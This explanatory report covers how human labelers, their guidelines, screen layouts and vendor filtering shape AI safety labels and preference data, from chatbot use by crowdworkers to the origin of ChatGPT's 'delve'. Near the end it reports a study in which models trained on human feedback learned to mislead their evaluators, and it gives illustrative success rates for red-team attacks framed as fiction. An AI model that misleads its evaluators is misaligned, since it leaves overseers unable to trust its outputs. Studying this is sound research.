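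The latest figures come from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), which reports a survey about drones run in July and August 2025. Xu and Malkin flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open question, or who said they had used AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The task and the method have both changed since 2023, so the Prolific figure is not evidence that AI use has fallen from a third. The 8% is close to the 10.9% found using the stricter signs in the earlier study.

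On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants came from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Xu and Malkin think this may indicate coordination. If so, one person with several accounts could be counted as several labelers. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting in another Mechanical Turk group, 29.4% of participants gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

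Nobody has published a comparable measurement for a managed vendor. The 404 Media report gives only workers' impressions. One contractor on OpenAI projects said that colleagues use AI "all the time" and regularly lose their jobs for it. Mercor, which employed two of the sources, said its contracts strictly prohibit language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. Surveys of researchers don't provide this measurement either. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers said they had seen machine-written responses. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, possibly because they were better at noticing them.

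All these measurements concern written text. The most similar safety data are red-team conversations and written explanations of grades. Harm labels and preference comparisons are harder to check, because the label "harmful" looks the same whether a person or a chatbot chose it. Agreement between labelers, the usual sign of quality, could even rise when labelers use chatbots. Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries their classifier marked as machine-written were more alike than the others, with similarity scores of 45.6% and 27.1%. If labelers who use chatbots also give similar verdicts, three votes may not represent three independent opinions.

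Suppose every labeler who uses a chatbot submits its answer, and all the chatbots agree. If 8% of labelers do this independently, chatbot answers make up the majority vote on about 2% of pairs. If a third do, the share is 26%, and if 83.7% do, it is 93%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for real harm labels, because nobody knows whether labelers use chatbots as often for choosing labels as for writing, where chatbots save more time.

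A vendor's activity log could help, since Xu and Malkin's main signals come from records of copying and pasting. Without one, reviewers have to rely on style and timing. The guidelines that 404 Media saw bar reviewers on OpenAI projects from using AI detectors and list signs to look for, such as repetitive phrasing, many em dashes and unusually fast work. Speed may be a weak clue. The people Xu and Malkin suspected were slower on their survey, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else, although the difference could be due to chance.

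Writing style can also lead reviewers to suspect the wrong people. In 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote that the word "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school (Ugwuanyi, 2026, *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*). A reviewer who followed Graham's rule could remove honest labelers from particular countries and unintentionally change the makeup of the pool.

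### Did labelers teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

Some commentators have suggested that ChatGPT's use of "delve" comes from its labelers. Alex Hern argued in the Guardian in 2024 that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and that African workers passed their usage on to the model. This explanation is right only if the word is more common where the labelers live, people from there supplied a large part of the training data, and their examples or choices made the model more likely to use it.

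ChatGPT's overuse of certain words is well documented. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million scientific abstracts and found that "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. They identified 21 such words that had spiked without an obvious explanation and that ChatGPT used significantly more than human authors did.

The evidence on Nigerian English is weaker than either side suggests. Juzek and Ward checked the International Corpus of English and found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any variety. But the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties, and "delve" appeared 0.58 times per million words even in the scientific abstracts of 2020. At that rate, a national sample would contain one example or none. Ugwuanyi used a much larger collection of online news and found that "delve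 into" was most frequent in several Asian Englishes, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and less frequent in those of Nigeria and Ghana. This counts against "delve" being distinctively Nigerian. It doesn't refute Hern's narrower claim, because Nigeria could rank below Malaysia and still be well above England, and because news is a different kind of writing from business English.

There is better evidence that the habit arises after a model's initial training. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continued the same 9,853 abstracts. One was the base model, and the other had been trained further, including on preferences. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 124.9 in the other version, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The further training also included practice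 in following instructions, among other things, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human preferences.

Juzek and Ward tested those preferences directly in both papers. In 2024 they showed 201 people in India pairs of abstracts, one with several of the 21 words and one without. The result was inconclusive. Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward had also forced ChatGPT to insert the words, which could make an abstract worse in other ways.

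For the 2025 experiment, Llama wrote hundreds of versions of each abstract, and the researchers paired versions of similar length, one that naturally contained many of the words Llama had come to favor and one that contained few. They removed any version with "delve" or the other 20 words, since people had become wary of them. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, and excluded 187 for failing attention checks, rushing or doing too little. The rest chose the version with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time.

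A preference that small could still affect a model. Under the reward-model formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.1 points between the two scores. Juzek and Ward argue that training at scale can turn such small preferences into fixed habits.

It is less certain that the preference exists. Their main statistical test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20 of them. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts, and reported that its average of 52.4% was highly significant. But they tested that average against zero, when no preference would be 50%. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the plausible range is roughly 49% to 56%, which includes 50%.

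Even a clear preference would not have shown that location was the cause, because the experiment had no comparison group from the United States or Britain. Juzek and Ward leave open whether the result comes from the labelers' age, dialect or location, or from the task itself. Someone who skims an unfamiliar abstract under time pressure may take an impressive word as a sign of quality wherever they live. An outside team could test this by giving the same pairs and time limit to people in Nigeria, India and the United States.

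Juzek and Ward note that the identities of the people who evaluate models' answers are not public, and that researchers can't ethically recreate the low pay and stress some of them work under. A direct test of whether Nigerian labelers led ChatGPT to use "delve" more often would need OpenAI's original comparisons of answers, with each labeler's country attached. Researchers could then train one model on all the comparisons and another without those from Nigeria, and count how often each writes "delve". OpenAI could run this test privately, but it would first have to ask its vendors for the labelers' countries if they never passed them on.

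## What the labelers were told

Two labelers with similar backgrounds and politics can correctly give opposite verdicts on the same reply if they work from different guidelines. For example, a user asks how phishing emails fool people, and the model explains that they copy a bank's logo and demand a quick response. A labeler should mark this reply harmful if the guidelines define a harmful reply as one that could help someone commit a crime, because a beginner at fraud could learn from it, but not if the guidelines count only replies that give steps a criminal could follow.

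Guidelines also include examples and later corrections, and a chat message can settle more cases than the written definition does. If a labeler asks about the phishing reply and a supervisor answers in chat that it counts only if it includes a template, labelers who read the message have a different rule from those who missed it.

### One definition, five screen layouts

Labels can change even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) varied only how the questions appeared on the screen. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific and asked them whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Everyone first read a tutorial with definitions and examples, and could reopen the definitions at any time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, and three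 people per layout judged each of the same 3,000 tweets.

| Layout | Judged hate speech | Judged offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Whole batch for hate speech, then again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Whole batch for offensive language, then again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

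Labelers who first went through their whole batch looking only for hate speech found a quarter more of it than labelers who saw both questions on one screen, a gap of 6.7 points. A few strict labelers could not easily have caused this gap. Each person judged up to 50 tweets, and even if one person's judgments had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the margin of error on the gap would be a little over three points. The single screen may have produced fewer labels because labelers feel finished after ticking one box. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout, since it takes the fewest clicks.

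A reader who knew the layout still couldn't correct for it by a fixed amount. Kern and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Beck and colleagues in which labelers marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In the later experiment, the same change of order for each tweet moved the figure in the same direction but by only 1.4 points, about a fifth as much.

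The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout and tested each model on labels from all five. For hate speech, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful tweets and on other tweets) ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, and for offensive language from 77.2% to 80.2%. These differences are modest, and models did no better when tested on labels from the layout they were trained on. The models disagreed about particular tweets, though, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.75 and 0.84 for hate speech. Kern and colleagues did not repeat any layout with new labelers, so some of that disagreement may come from the change of people.

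The evidence is therefore stronger for an effect on the labels than for a large effect on the models. For a harm rate like the 12% in the example order, only the effect on the labels matters, because the labels are the result. A research group that released only the text of its guidelines would omit the layout, and only about a third of the NLP papers in the audit described earlier released guidelines at all.

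### Examples that labelers copy

Guidelines usually contain examples, and labelers who write text may imitate them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for this imitation in 14 English-language datasets that test reading and reasoning, none of which is a safety dataset. For each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern in the examples given to labelers, then searched for it in what the labelers wrote. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the items the labelers wrote. In one dataset, which tests whether models know how long events last, all three examples in the instructions used the words "how long", and so did 87.6% of the labelers' questions.

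Parmar and colleagues compared questions that people wrote with and without examples for two of the datasets, including the one about time. The pattern was much less common without examples, which suggests that labelers didn't write "how long" only because it is the natural way to ask. This comparison is better evidence than the averages because the task was the same and only the examples differed.

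The copied patterns also made some models look better than they were. Parmar and colleagues trained models on seven of the datasets and scored their answers out of 100. Smaller models averaged 56.4 on test items that had the pattern and 52.4 on items without it. The gap was smaller for larger models, which averaged 54.8 and 53.4. All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the effect on a current model's score may be even smaller, though that would not stop labelers from copying the examples.

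In safety work, the closest task is red teaming. Suppose that 5% of attacks framed as fiction succeed against a model, and 15% of other attacks do. If the examples in the guidelines feature novelists and lead labelers to frame 60% of their attacks as fiction, the measured success rate is 9%. With other examples, the share of fiction might fall to 20%, and the measured rate for the same model would be 13%. A second team that wrote its own examples could easily get a different rate without knowing why.

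### InstructGPT's change of priorities

Guidelines can also change on purpose between training and testing. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), records such a change unusually clearly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI to write and compare answers. When a user asks for something dangerous, the most helpful answer may also be the most harmful. The researchers prioritized helpfulness in the training data, but for the final evaluation they asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, which the paper describes as what the researchers really cared about.

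A labeler might compare two answers to a request for a way into a neighbor's wifi network, one that gives instructions and one that refuses. Under the guidelines, the labeler should choose the instructions when producing training data but the refusal in the final evaluation. Anyone who saw both votes without the guidelines would probably conclude that the labeler was unreliable.

Mixing the two kinds of vote would also distort a reward model's scores. If half the votes on such pairs favor complying and half favor refusing, the formula described earlier gives the lowest loss when both answers score the same, although neither set of guidelines rates them as equally good.

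Ouyang and colleagues treated the two stages differently because putting harmlessness first in training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse, which they left to future work. The difference may have affected few comparisons, since labelers flagged 6.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as sensitive. This figure is a rough guide, because a sensitive prompt doesn't always force a choice between helpfulness and harmlessness, and the questions labelers answered about each prompt changed during the project. Still, sensitive prompts are the ones a safety researcher would most want to study.

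The researchers also stopped having labelers mark whether each answer was "potentially harmful", because this required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. For instance, toxic text is harmful when a customer-service chatbot produces it but useful for training a toxicity filter. Labelers instead answered narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

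This is direct evidence that the word "harmful" was too vague on its own, even for labelers who had passed a screening test and received detailed instructions, and who could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The replacement questions did not fully solve the problem, because one of them still asked whether the answer gave "harmful advice".

### A published policy is not a labeler's guidelines

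When guidelines leave a question open, labelers rely on their own assumptions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which labelers ranked possible answers to messages about self-harm. Some favored answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. The evidence is anecdotal, but the mistake is easy to understand. A labeler who thinks a person in danger needs someone to call will prefer an answer with a phone number, unless the guidelines address where the user lives.

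A company's published policy might not have prevented this. Mu and colleagues distinguish a content policy, which defines the unsafe requests, from a behavior policy, which sets out whether the model should refuse each kind briefly, refuse it with sympathy or comply. Labelers then need guidelines for scoring actual answers. In a simplified example, the researchers use a scale from 1 to 7 for a request the model should refuse outright. An answer with a short apology and a refusal earns a 7. The labeler takes off a point for each fault, such as a judgmental tone, and gives a 1 to any answer with forbidden content.

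Readers can know the behavior policy and still be unable to explain the labels. Suppose the policy calls for a sympathetic refusal when a user asks about methods of self-harm. Two answers refuse kindly, but one gives the US hotline number and the other suggests calling local emergency services. Both follow the policy, so only the scoring rules or the labelers' own assumptions can explain why labelers preferred one.

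OpenAI has published rules for ChatGPT's behavior since the product's early days. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reported that these included guidelines on subjects such as hate, violence and sex. On a touchy subject like racism, the chatbot was supposed to offer other people's viewpoints and avoid judging one group as good or bad. If two answers both did this, a labeler would have needed another rule to choose between them.

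Internal rules can also allow things outsiders would not expect. In August 2025, Reuters obtained Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages for staff and contractors who built and trained its AI products. According to the Reuters headline, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025) on his blog, Meta's rules had let chatbots hold "sensual" chats with children and offer false medical information. Willison was appalled by the contents but called such documents some of the best available descriptions of how companies expect their systems to behave. A labeler following those rules could have approved an answer that most people would call harmful, and the label alone would not have revealed the rule.

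Mu and colleagues' own solution was to have a language model apply the rules in place of human labelers. They split the policies into yes-or-no statements, such as "Response contains a short apology", and asked the model whether each statement was true of an answer. They also released the exact wording, so outsiders can read the criteria behind each judgment. But the labels also depended on which model applied the rules, so outsiders need to know the grader as well as the criteria. The smallest grader matched the researchers' own judgments 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

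### Surge AI's safety guidelines

One vendor's guidelines became public by accident. According to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), Surge left an 83-page document titled "Updated Safety Guidance" on Google Docs, where anyone with the link could open it. The document was last updated on July 16, 2024. Surge took it down after the magazine contacted it.

Many of the rules separated requests that look nearly the same:

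| The chatbot should refuse | The chatbot may answer |
|---|---|
| "How do I break into an office building?" | "How do people break into office buildings?", in general terms |
| A request for instructions to make a 3D gun | Questions about how guns are manufactured and how they compare |
| A request for an essay claiming that all gay people push an agenda | A request for a joke about gay people, if the joke isn't insulting |

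The same burglar could ask both questions about office buildings, so a second team working from its own sense of harm might well refuse both or answer both. To reproduce Surge's labels, that team would need to know that a general explanation was acceptable and that the wording of the question mattered.

The introduction told labelers that most of the changes let chatbots do "MORE than we allowed them to do before". It also warned that they might be "misreading the rules or overthinking it" if they marked as unsafe an answer they personally thought was fine. The older rules were therefore stricter, and labels made under the two versions don't mean the same thing.

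In the example order, suppose 300 of the 1,200 replies that labelers marked harmful were general explanations of how criminals work. If the guidelines permitted such explanations, the harm rate would fall from 12% to 9%. A reader who compared the two rates without seeing the guidelines would think the model had become a quarter less harmful, even though it had not changed.

Detailed rules like these reduce the influence of labelers' own politics and backgrounds. If labelers follow them closely, the labels are evidence of how well an answer fits the company's rules, but weak evidence of what ordinary people consider harmful. If a paper reports "human judgments of harm" without including the guidelines, readers can't tell which of these it measured.

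Under the guidelines, labelers also had to mark claims that AI would take over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Inc. took this to mean that Surge did not consider superintelligent AI a cause for concern, and Thomas le Bonniec, a researcher on digital labor, told the magazine that the omission reflected "techno-solutionist" thinking. But the quoted rule only covers how to classify a claim, and someone who worries about AI takeover could still agree that a chatbot's remark about it is not dangerous content. A researcher looking for such remarks, however, would miss them by searching only the items marked as safety problems.

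Surge told Inc. that the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". It said the examples were deliberately provocative, so that its models could learn to recognize danger. The document was last updated only a year before the article, though Surge may have written the first version much earlier. The claim about internal research is harder to assess, because the introduction addressed people who were marking chatbot answers as unsafe, and they could have been working on either Surge's own research or a client's order.

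Inc.'s article does not connect the document to any particular client or dataset, so we can't assume that all of Surge's customers received labels made under these rules. For example, the document banned medical advice completely, but the website list for Anthropic's models allowed labelers to use the New England Journal of Medicine, according to Business Insider's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*. The two documents don't necessarily conflict, since a model can discuss medicine without giving advice, but they may well come from projects with different rules.

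### Working backward from labels to rules

If the guidelines are missing, researchers can try to infer the criteria from the labels. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) treat this as a compression problem. They set a maximum number of principles and look for the list that best lets a language model reproduce the labelers' choices.

The method starts by showing a language model individual comparisons and asking it to propose principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". It then groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. Next, it tests how often each principle picks the answer the labeler picked, drops those that don't help or rarely apply, and ranks the rest by correct choices minus incorrect ones. The top-ranked principles form the final list.

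Findeis and colleagues first tried this on small artificial datasets with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The inferred principles were often close to the real ones. For a harder test, they took 648 human comparisons and reversed the labels, so that the answer people had rejected counted as correct. They derived principles from half the comparisons and tested them on the other half. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 34% of the reversed labels without the principles and 61% with them.

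On the original labels, the principles gave GPT-4o no advantage, since it already tended to choose the same answers as people. This seriously limits the method's use for recovering lost guidelines, because it is better at exposing strange rules than at confirming ordinary ones. If labelers were told to prefer truthful and polite answers, a language model would mostly do so unprompted, so a good match with their labels would be weak evidence that the inferred list was right.

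Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder describes each difference with about four features from a set of 32. A language model names each feature, for example "refuses user's request", after examining five pairs with a high value for it. The researchers then calculate how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for the answer's length.

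Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The features predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one dataset, some labelers had explained their choices in writing. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, but 33% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features. The method therefore finds something real about labelers' reasons, though chance could explain a good part of the overlap.

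Some of the datasets recorded opposite preferences about safety. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, an answer's chance of winning was 14 points lower if it engaged with a violent or illegal request that the other answer refused. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. Different guidelines may explain part of this contrast, but the two datasets also had different raters, questions and answers.

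LMArena voters' preference against refusals had a large effect on training. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the safe answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in a standard test, where guessing would give 25%. Movva and colleagues then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the clearest contrast between a refusal and unsafe content, much as if the voters had been following a rule to prefer refusals. The safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the test's other questions. They also report that Inverse Constitutional AI missed this preference, so a list of inferred principles can leave out the one that matters most for safety.

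Neither method can detect a rule that labelers had no chance to apply. If no answer in a dataset contains a phone number, the labels can't show whether there was a rule about hotlines. Identical instructions can also leave different traces in the labels when the answers differ. Two of the seven datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and varied mostly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment used one model, asked for answers reflecting diverse values, so its answers varied more in content.

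An inferred rule can also fit the labels and still be wrong. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability had a 34-point lower chance of winning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because three quarters of the labelers described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. But the rules "reject environmental advice" and "reject irrelevant advice" would have produced similar labels on those pairs. Findeis and colleagues likewise warn that several lists of principles may explain the same data equally well, and that they can't establish whether labelers used any of them.

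More data of the same kind doesn't always help. If the lost guidelines told labelers to prefer refusals, and the refusal was the shorter answer in all 1,000 pairs, a rule to prefer the shorter answer would produce the same labels. No analysis of the file could show which rule the labelers had followed. If the refusal was longer in 50 of the pairs, the labels on those 50 would probably show it. Without such pairs, a second team might adopt the wrong rule, match every original label, and discover the mistake only when a newer model began to write long refusals.

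## What was filtered out

Researchers who try to recover lost guidelines from labels can use only the labels they received. Vendors and research groups have usually removed some by then, often because labelers disagreed. In the example order, the vendor collected 33,000 judgments and delivered 30,000. If most of the missing 3,000 came from labelers with a stricter idea of harm, the delivered file has a lower harm rate than the full set, and researchers can't tell this from the file.

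### Where labels disappear

Filtering starts before anyone has labeled anything and continues until the research group runs its analysis.

| What disappears | Who removes it | What the client normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who fail the entrance test | Vendor | A description of the people hired, seldom the number rejected |
| Labelers dropped during the work, with their labels | Vendor | Finished judgments from their replacements |
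| Items that a labeler skips | Labeler | Nothing, if someone else fills the gap |
| Votes that a reviewer overrules or a majority outvotes | Vendor or client | Only the final label, unless the contract asks for every vote |
| Batches that fail inspection | Client | The batch and the reason for refusing it |
| Rows deleted during cleaning | Client | Everything |

The table describes an order in which the client didn't ask the vendor for additional information. The client can fully account for the last two rows but knows little about the first three. Contracts differ, and a client that asks for more information may get it.

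Skipped items are easy to overlook. The labeling screen for OpenAI's InstructGPT had a Skip button next to Submit. A labeler might skip a reply because it is upsetting, about chemistry, or too close to call. If the vendor then passes the reply to someone who decides faster, the file shows a confident verdict on an item the first labeler could not decide.

InstructGPT's researchers also dropped ties before training the reward model, although they had encouraged labelers to mark two answers as tied when the quality was similar. This is understandable, since the usual formula needs one chosen and one rejected answer. But if labelers thought two refusals equally good, the reward model learned nothing from that opinion. The researchers could report this step because they carried it out themselves.

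In their audit of NLP papers, Kunilovskaya and colleagues treat filtering after labeling as a detail that authors should report for every task. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) give a short but good account of it in *PluriHarms*, for which they asked people on Prolific to rate how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer various questions. They report that 202 people took a qualification test and all passed its language questions. The first 108 to respond joined the main study, and eight of those failed at least one of three attention checks. The published ratings come from the remaining 100, so readers know what happened to everyone. A managed vendor that recruited the same people could have delivered the same 100 sets of ratings without mentioning the other eight.

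### Two ways to choose labelers

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published opposite approaches to selecting labelers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI wanted people who would notice sensitive content, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political or judgmental text. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the researchers labeled a set of prompts and answers themselves and measured how often each candidate's flags matched theirs. They also compared candidates' rankings of answers with their own, scored candidates' replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, and asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, but aimed for at least 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and a score of 6 for the written replies.

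For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic spot-checked labelers' writing instead of filtering labelers by agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. When they later compared labelers' choices with those of Anthropic's researchers, the choices matched only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

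Many of Anthropic's labelers would probably have missed OpenAI's 75% cutoff, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the two companies used different questions and answers. The 63% agreement between labelers and researchers is also hard to interpret. Some labelers may have been careless, some may have had different values from the researchers, and some pairs of answers may have been so similar that the choice was arbitrary. Bai and colleagues kept all the labelers, which preserved any real disagreement along with the noise.

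Checking the writing is still a filter that favors people who are fluent and educated in English, and the link between good prose and good judgment about harm was a conjecture. Bai and colleagues also tried a broader, international group of Mechanical Turk workers and concluded from spot checks, not a systematic study, that its work was considerably worse. Anyone replicating their selection would need to know which writing they liked. Anyone replicating InstructGPT would need the researchers' own answers to the screening test, because those answers determined who passed.

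### A cleaner pool with a lower harm rate

A modified version of the example order shows how a filter can raise agreement while changing the result. Of the 10,000 pairs, 10% are clearly harmful, 70% are clearly harmless and 20% are borderline. Every labeler gets the clear pairs right. On borderline pairs, the 70% of labelers who are lenient choose "harmful" with probability 0.3, and the 30% who are strict choose it with probability 0.8.

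Across the whole pool, the average chance that a labeler marks a borderline pair harmful is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45. The share of "harmful" judgments is therefore 10% plus 45% of 20%, or 19%. Two randomly chosen labelers always agree on clear pairs. They agree on a borderline pair if both choose "harmful" (0.45²) or both choose "harmless" (0.55²), which happens 50.5% of the time. Overall, they agree on 90.1% of pairs.

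| Labelers kept | Judgments marked harmful | Pairs with a harmful majority | Agreement between two labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 19% | 18.5% | 90.1% |
| Lenient labelers only | 16% | 14.3% | 91.6% |
| Strict labelers only | 26% | 27.9% | 93.6% |

If the vendor removes the strict labelers and has lenient ones redo their work, the harm rate falls to 16% and agreement rises to 91.6%. The client receives the same number of judgments, with a better quality score. But the 16% doesn't describe how the original pool of labelers would judge these replies.

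Agreement would rise even further if the vendor removed the lenient majority. Higher agreement therefore shows only that the people who stayed are more alike, not that they were the right people to keep.

A vendor that compared each labeler with the rest of the pool would struggle to separate lenient labelers from strict ones, because a lenient labeler would agree with a random colleague on 90.4% of pairs and a strict one on 89.4%. An answer key written by the researchers separates them easily. If the researchers consider all the borderline pairs harmless, a lenient labeler will match the key on 94% of pairs, on average, and a strict labeler on 84%. A 90% cutoff would then remove nearly all the strict labelers. If the researchers consider the borderline pairs harmful, lenient labelers average 86% and strict ones 96%, and the same cutoff removes the lenient ones. The same applicants and cutoff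 would therefore produce a harm rate of about 16% with the first key and 26% with the second.

Whether a cutoff removes strict labelers also depends on how many test questions are borderline. A 75% cutoff like InstructGPT's would keep both lenient and strict labelers if only a fifth of the questions were borderline. If half were borderline and the researchers considered them harmless, lenient labelers would average 85% and strict ones 60%, which is below the cutoff. If a paper reports the cutoff but not the test, readers can't tell whether anyone was removed for being strict.

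Majority voting then hides most of the remaining disagreement. With the full pool and three votes per pair, about 1,485 of the 2,000 borderline pairs would get a two-to-one split.

*BeaverTails* (2023) describes a safety dataset labeled by 70 full-time workers whom a vendor called AIJet managed. The researchers accepted a batch only if agreement in their inspection reached 90%. At first, agreement was between 60% and 70%. The two sides disagreed about how correct an answer had to be to count as harmless, and about how an assistant should treat subjects such as gun control and marijuana legalization. The researchers concluded that their own criteria had been too simple. Over two months, agreement rose to between 88% and 92%.

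Clearer criteria are a good reason for agreement to rise, and on this account much of the early disagreement was not the labelers' fault. But labelers who disagree with a research team about gun control can also learn to label as the team does, so that their later labels reflect the team's view more and their own less. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which describes a similar 90% rule, acknowledges that demanding complete agreement could add the researchers' own biases to the data, and says it would also be unrealistic and too expensive for the vendor.

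Under that rule, the researchers checked at least 10% of each batch they reviewed, so whether a batch passed depended partly on which items they checked. If they check 100 items from a batch of 1,000, the batch will pass about a third of the time if its true agreement rate is 88%, and fail about one time in six if the rate is 92%.

### The second ImageNet

Choosing items by the votes they received can distort a comparison as much as choosing people can. The best-known case is ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that became the standard test for image recognition in the 2010s. Its creators showed candidate photographs to workers on Mechanical Turk and kept those that enough workers said contained the named object.

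In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to make a new ImageNet test set by the original process. They collected photographs from Flickr, asked workers about each one, and selected them so that the share of workers who accepted a photograph matched the original test set. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs. Recht and colleagues thought this was because the new photographs were slightly harder, not because years of competition had fitted the models to the old test.

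Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching. A handful of votes gives only a rough estimate of how clear a photograph is, so photographs with the same vote count can be clearer on average in one collection than in another. Suppose workers accept a clear photograph 90% of the time and an ambiguous one 60% of the time, and a team keeps photographs that exactly eight of ten workers accepted. If 80% of the candidates were clear, 87% of the selected photographs will be clear. If only 40% were clear, the figure is 52%, which makes the second set much harder even though the vote counts are identical.

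After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Finding the problem required the selection rule and workers' votes on individual images, because the two finished sets of photographs were not enough to reveal it. The second team was also trying hard to follow a public method, which is a better starting point than most buyers of harm labels have. A safety team that keeps only pairs with unanimous votes could make the same mistake if its second batch of candidates contains more borderline replies than its first.

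### Why groups still need to filter

Careless answers also bias a harm rate, so keeping every label is not a safe alternative. In the modified order, if one in every ten judgments were made by coin flip, the rate would rise from 19% to 22.1%, about as much as removing the strict labelers lowered it.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of training on human feedback, warns that noisy labels can seriously harm the trained model. It gives two standard ways of screening labelers, by their agreement with each other and by their agreement with experts. It also notes that agreement can stay low after screening, even between labelers and the researchers.

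Filtering is easiest to defend when the questions have correct answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments on whether people could spot a model's mistakes before and after the model was trained on human feedback. For the question-answering part, the researchers hired 45 teachers, writers, editors and college students through Upwork and had each evaluate ten of the model's arguments as training. They then removed people with very low accuracy, especially those who blindly agreed with the model. This was reasonable because someone who approves every argument, whether clumsy or persuasive, can't help show that one model is more misleading than another.

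Even this kind of test is unreliable when it is short. Dismissing everyone who got five or fewer out of ten right would remove about 15% of the people whose true accuracy was 70%. The test also removes the people who might be easiest to mislead, so the error rate among evaluators who passed may be lower than the general public's.

### Labelers who contradict themselves

Giving opposite answers to the same question is harder to defend than disagreeing with other people, which might be a difference of opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such contradictions in two datasets. One was PRISM, in which people sometimes rated the same exchange with a chatbot more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

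The other dataset was PluriHarms, in which 100 people each rated the same 150 questions from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible), on the assumption that an AI system would answer helpfully and accurately. One person gave 93 to a question about how a security researcher finds weaknesses in an app without exploiting them, but 12 to a request for detailed steps to do much the same thing. Across three pairs of questions that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 70.8% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. A single researcher chose the pairs, so some of the gaps may reflect real differences between the questions.

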